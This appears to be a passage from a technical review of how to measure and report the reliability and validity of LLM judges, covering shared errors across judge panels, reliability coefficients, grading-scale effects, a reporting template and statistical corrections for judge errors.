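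*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures shared errors on pairs of answers from RewardBench 2 and on safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the average error correlation, the equivalent number of independent judges, and majority-vote accuracy.

| Panel | RewardBench 2: correlation, equivalent, accuracy | Safety pairs: correlation, equivalent, accuracy |
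|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 0.20, 2.8, 70.5% | 0.29, 2.3, 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42, 1.6, 88.2% | 0.32, 1.8, 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56, 1.4, 93.3% | 0.60, 1.4, 68.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19, 3.8, 91.5% | 0.25, 3.1, 71.3% |

Choosing frontier judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. The majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok was 68% accurate on the safety pairs, while its members averaged 71%. Adding weaker open-weight models brought in more independent errors, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier judges' errors on RewardBench 2. The combined panel was the most accurate on safety, but it beat the three frontier judges by only about ten pairs out of 300. On RewardBench 2, those three judges were more accurate without the weaker models.

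Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. In a separate experiment with ten open-weight judges (five models with two prompts each), Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the answers the benchmark labels as better. In up to 28% of the draws, this preference was significant only when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent.

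Some of the correlation among accurate judges may come from faulty labels. If two judges make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs and 3% of the reference labels are wrong, both judges will usually disagree with the wrong labels, so their measured errors will have a correlation of about 0.33 rather than 0. Their measured accuracy would be 92%, the same as the average for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok on RewardBench 2. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, which make far more mistakes.

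The high correlation on safety pairs may be compatible with Messing's finding that frontier judges disagree more about which answers are safe, because a judge can choose the better of two answers without deciding how cautious an answer must be. Messing's figure is also a share of the total variance, so it can rise because the other components are smaller. If the same frontier judges and several humans labeled each of a few hundred borderline answers, the results would show how much of the judges' disagreement averaging can remove and how many of their errors they share.

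## How to report a judge's validity

Developers can test a judge extensively and still report a number that mostly reflects the test material. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this happens. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, deciding in advance which of ten facts each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each fact as present or absent.

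### A reliability figure that mostly describes the answers

The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, is a standard measure of internal consistency, meaning how far success on one part of a test goes with success on the others. For $K$ yes-or-no parts it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers marked as containing fact $k$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is about 0 if the facts occur independently, and it rises if some answers contain most of the facts and others contain few.

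On the 180 answers with usable judge output, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have scored about the same, so 0.52 can't be taken as the judge's reliability. The two values are this close partly by luck, because the judge's errors clustered in certain answers, which raised its coefficient. Errors scattered at random would have given about 0.47.

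Zhu then simulated a judge with the same 4.7% error rate and changed only how much the number of facts varied between answers. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that got 10% of verdicts wrong and one that got 20% wrong had almost the same coefficient, 0.45 and 0.46, because the second graded a more varied set of answers.

Generalizability theory explains why. If judge $j$ marks fact $k$ in answer $i$, the score is

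$$X_{ik} = (\mu + \nu_j) + (\nu_i + \nu_{ij}) + (\nu_k + \nu_{jk}) + (\nu_{ik} + \nu_{ijk,e})$$

With one judge and one prompt, $j$ never changes, so an analysis can estimate only the variance of each bracket as a whole. The judge's severity shifts every score equally, so it adds no variance. Leniency towards particular answers looks like a real difference between answers, and leniency towards particular facts looks like a difference in how common those facts are. A researcher needs either correct verdicts or several judges or prompts to separate the judge from the material, and more answers would not help.

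Measured against the correct verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the facts that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite.

### Does low reliability mean that a model cannot judge?

Zhu also criticises an approach that does vary the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a method from educational testing that models each score as depending on a hidden quality and on the question asked. Versions of the judge's prompt take the place of test questions. Besides the original, there is one version with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The probability that item $i$ gets a score of at least $k$ with prompt $p$ is

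$$P(X_{ip} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_i - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the item's quality, $\alpha_p$ is how sharply scores respond to quality under that prompt, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a score of $k$ or more becomes likelier than not. Reliability is then the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates:

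$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_i)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_i) + \overline{\sigma_i^2}}$$

Choi and colleagues regard 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value, a convention in psychological testing. They write that a model below this value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the value, like KR-20, also depends on how much the items differ.

The method itself has strengths. It measures sensitivity to the prompt separately from $\rho$, and all seven judges scored the same items, so differences between judges do not come from the choice of items. Choi and colleagues also compare a judge with people only after it passes the consistency checks. This order makes sense because agreement is hard to interpret if a typo can change the scores. Whatever causes a low $\rho$, a judge that cannot tell the items apart is of little use for ranking them.

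Their results nevertheless support Zhu's objection to the threshold. All seven judges had a $\rho$ between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether replies in a dialogue were understandable. GPT-4o's $\rho$ for how natural the replies sounded was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale. A high $\rho$ can also be misleading. It was between 0.80 and 0.96 for ratings of images, even though the judges' scores had almost no correlation with human scores. A $\rho$ below 0.7 is therefore a reason not to rely on that combination of judge, prompt, scale and items, but it is weak evidence about what the model can do elsewhere.

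### Reporting proposals from 2026

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes five cards with 45 questions about a judge's context, criteria, prototyping, pipeline and evaluation. The questions include whose values the criteria embed, whether the concept should be evaluated at all, and what harm an incorrect result could cause. The cards follow a principle from measurement theory that validity applies to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, so a judge validated on news summaries needs new evidence before it grades medical ones. However, none of the questions covers how many people rated each item or how reliable their ratings were.

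Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, propose two tests. In the first, the judge compares two identical answers and should declare a tie. In the second, it compares answers of different quality and should choose the better one. The second test is needed because a judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on the first. The researchers gave both tests to two Qwen judges on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, with a neutral and a strict version of the instructions. Neither judge preferred one of two identical answers. But one judge chose the answer labelled as better only 59% of the time with the strict instructions, compared with 82% with the neutral ones.

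Usami and colleagues report results for each type of input because totals can hide failures. One small model correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were blank. Its pooled error rate of 67% is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary text. In a larger test, a judge met both overall targets under the strict instructions but chose the labelled answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons about following precise instructions.

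Zhu and Zhang wrote their checklist after ending a study early. They had planned to test whether a model could predict from partial solutions which answers would be correct. They had decided in advance that when the model scored the same candidates twice, the median correlation between the two rankings had to be at least 0.90. It was 0.40, so they stopped before reaching their main question. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the model could not meet their targets. Their checklist therefore starts with the exact version of the model, the variation between repeated scores and the size of the differences the judge has to detect. Researchers who cannot fill in an entry should write "unmeasured".

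These proposals largely agree that a result applies to a whole configuration, including the prompt, the settings and the software that reads the output, not just to a named model. They also call for separate evidence of consistency and correctness, and for more than a single overall score. Their main gap is on subjective tasks, because none of the researchers had to deal with an unreliable human reference. Zhu's answers and Zhu and Zhang's arithmetic problems have known solutions, and Usami and colleagues take the benchmark's labels as given.

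### The grading scale changes the result

The grading scale is also part of the configuration. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement between the average human and model scores with an intraclass correlation that also falls when one group scores more harshly than the other.

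| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did better on MT-Bench. With only 25 items per benchmark, these differences are too uncertain to support a general rule. They are still large enough that researchers should not compare judges tested on different scales.

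The pooled figures also overstate reliability on some tasks. The six models' average score had a reliability of 0.94 across all items, but only 0.57 on SummEval and 0.63 on MT-Bench. Pooling very different tasks makes the items more varied, which raises the coefficient for the same reason that KR-20 rose in Zhu's simulation.

### A reporting template

The table is a completed template for the invented grading task from earlier sections, where the judge correlates at 0.70 with the mean of five teachers. The reliability, the ceiling and the single-teacher figure follow from the variance components. The other details are made up for illustration.

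| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and use | The judge ranks practice essays so that teachers can read the weakest first |
| Panel and instructions | Five secondary-school teachers, one-page guide, scale from 1 to 5, no discussion |
| Raters per item and their reliability | Five per essay; reliability 0.44 for one teacher and 0.80 for the mean |
| Agreement with the five-teacher mean | Judge 0.70, one further teacher 0.60, ceiling 0.89 |
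| Results by level of consensus | Average miss where teachers agreed most: judge 0.4 points, held-out teacher 0.5. Elsewhere: 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Severity and direction of errors | 0.3 points harsher than the panel on average, 0.5 on the best fifth of essays |
| Prompts, runs and versions | Average score moves by 0.2 points across three wordings and 0.02 across runs; one dated model version |
| Intervals | 200 essays from 20 assignments; 0.58 to 0.79 for the judge's 0.70, resampling whole assignments |
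| Not measured | Other kinds of rater, repeat ratings by the same teacher, later model versions, outside evidence of essay quality |

The claim comes first because it determines which statistics matter. The judge's severity doesn't affect how the essays rank, but it would matter if the school wanted to fail essays that scored below 3.

The report has to describe the panel because two reliable panels can disagree almost completely, as SummEval's did. The instructions and scale belong on the same line because changing either can change the agreement. A reader can use the number of ratings per essay and their reliability to recalculate the ceiling, or to work out what it would be with ten teachers.

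The judge, the single teacher and the ceiling all need to be compared with the same target. With five teachers, holding one out leaves a mean of four, with which that teacher would correlate at 0.58. Comparing this with the judge's 0.70 against all five would give the judge a small unfair advantage. The researcher can either estimate the teacher's correlation with a five-person mean, which is 0.60, or test the judge against the same means of four, where it would score 0.68.

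Breaking results down by how much human raters agree shows whether the judge makes mistakes on essays that people find easy, provided that the researcher uses one set of ratings to sort the essays and another to set the human baseline. The direction of the errors also matters when one kind is worse than the other. A safety judge that wrongly accepts 10% of harmful answers can have the same accuracy as one that wrongly rejects 10% of harmless answers, even though the two have different problems.

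The report should cover different wordings of the scoring instructions as well as repeated runs. It should also name the judge's exact version, because an update can shift every score. Zhu suggests testing paraphrases of the instructions, but three are too few for a precise estimate. In simulations of a judge with a true coefficient of around 0.87, studies with three wordings gave estimates from 0.67 to 0.99.

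Confidence intervals should account for how the items are grouped. Answers to the same question share a checklist, so Zhu resampled the 13 questions instead of the individual verdicts. This gave an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for the judge's error rate. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, about 3.7% to 5.7%. In the essay example, treating the 200 essays as independent would narrow the interval from 0.58–0.79 to 0.62–0.77.

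The last line prevents readers from taking a missing result as a good one. It should also list the cases where the judge failed to produce a score. With a pass mark of five facts, Zhu's judge made the right pass-fail decision on 92.8% of the answers it scored, but on only 79.5% of all 210 answers if unusable outputs count as errors.

### What the example supports

The researcher could claim that, on essays like these, the judge predicts the average score of five such teachers better than one further teacher would, if an interval for the difference between the two correlations (0.70 and 0.60) excludes zero. Separate intervals for the two correlations are not enough, because both come from the same essays. By the formulas from earlier sections, the average of two further teachers would also correlate at 0.70 with the panel, so the researcher could fairly describe the judge as "about as informative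 as two teachers".

That is good enough for deciding which essays a teacher should read first. It does not show that the judge can assign final grades, that it measures writing quality apart from these teachers' tastes, or that other teachers would agree. "Human-level" would be a poor description because it suggests that the judge could replace the people who supplied the standard.

### When the ratio to the ceiling misleads

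Dividing 0.70 by 0.89 gives 0.78, which estimates the judge's correlation with the average of an unlimited number of similar teachers. The ratio is useful because it does not depend on how many teachers rated each essay. With ten teachers, the judge would correlate at 0.74 and the ceiling would be 0.94, but the ratio would still be 0.78. The ratio is a correlation, not a percentage of correct answers. Squaring it shows that the judge accounts for about 61% of the variance in what teachers in general think of these essays.

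The ratio still depends on how much the essays differ in quality. Suppose the judge's scores equal each essay's universe score plus random error. A ratio of 0.78 then implies an error variance of about 0.25. If the essays were more alike, with an item component of 0.10 instead of 0.40, the same judge with the same error variance would correlate at 0.38 with the five-teacher mean. The ceiling would fall to 0.71 and the ratio to 0.53. A low ratio on a narrow set of items therefore does not mean that the judge has become less accurate.

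Ratios to the ceiling are especially unreliable when people barely agree. For the occupational ratings described earlier, the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40, so a judge with a correlation of 0.12 could be at anywhere from 30% to 86% of it. Even at 86%, the judge would be close to the limit of a reference that hardly distinguishes the items, and the sensible response would be to collect better ratings.

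The ratio also understates a judge's validity if the raters share errors after seeing one another's scores, and it rises when a judge copies the panel's biases. It should therefore appear alongside the raw correlation, the ceiling and an interval.

### Correcting a final estimate for the judge's errors

Often the purpose of a judge is to estimate a total, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would find acceptable. If a researcher knows how often the judge is wrong, they can correct the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the corrected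 share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. People label another 200 answers from the same chatbot, 100 as acceptable and 100 as unacceptable. The judge accepts 90 of the acceptable answers and 30 of the unacceptable ones. Sensitivity is therefore 0.90 and specificity is 0.70, so the corrected share of acceptable answers is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 50%.

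Prediction-powered inference reaches the same figure more directly. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, the researcher subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled answers from its result on the rest. Here the judge accepted 120 of the 200 labelled answers and people accepted 100, so the judge is 10 points too generous, and 60% becomes 50%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds only part of the judge's information:

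$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the share of labelled answers that people accepted, and $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepted. The weight $\lambda$ minimises the variance, and a less accurate judge gets a lower weight.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 1,000 labels, uncorrected | 60% | ±3 points |
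| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 50% | ±7 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise, but it is the only one that is wrong. This judge also adds little information. Correcting for its sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than using human labels alone, and PPI++ is only slightly better than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before their correction can be more precise than human labels alone, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for their correction to be more precise, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

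The methods also fail in different situations. Suppose the 200 labelled answers had come from a better chatbot, with 75% acceptable answers. The judge would also accept 75% of them, because it would wrongly accept as many answers as it wrongly rejected. Prediction-powered inference would therefore make no correction and leave the estimate at 60%, while the sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 50%.

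That advantage disappears if the judge's accuracy depends on which chatbot wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

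Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model being compared. The value was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning against applying a shared correction to both. But this check can miss errors. On mathematics questions, the values were closer and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Qwen ahead.

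### Corrections with disputed human labels

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree about which answers are acceptable, or that some procedure has settled their disagreements. On a subjective task, the choice of procedure can change the result more than the correction does. Suppose each of a chatbot's answers is acceptable to 60% of people. One human label per answer gives an acceptance rate of 60%, a majority vote of five people gives 68%, and a majority vote of a very large panel gives 100%. A correction will reproduce the rate given by whichever procedure produced the labels, and its interval will not account for the differences between procedures.

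Prediction-powered inference works better if the researcher defines the target as the average judgment of people like those on the panel. Each labelled answer then needs only one label, from a randomly chosen person, because disagreement widens the interval without biasing the estimate. The labelled answers must also be a random sample, or the analysis must account for how the researcher chose them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the choice of answers to label does not depend on earlier labels. Sending people only the answers on which judges disagree would break that assumption.

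Sensitivity and specificity are harder to justify on subjective tasks because they assume two kinds of answer, with a fixed error rate for each. A judge might accept 95% of the answers that nearly everyone likes but only 70% of those that a narrow majority likes. Its sensitivity then depends on the proportion of borderline answers in the sample, so a value measured on one dataset may be wrong for another.

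No correction removes a bias that the human raters share. If 20% of answers were truly acceptable and raters mislabelled a random tenth of all answers, they would label 26% as acceptable, and collecting more labels would only make that estimate more precise. A researcher could correct the same judge's scores towards SummEval's expert panel or its crowd panel and get two precise but incompatible sets of results.
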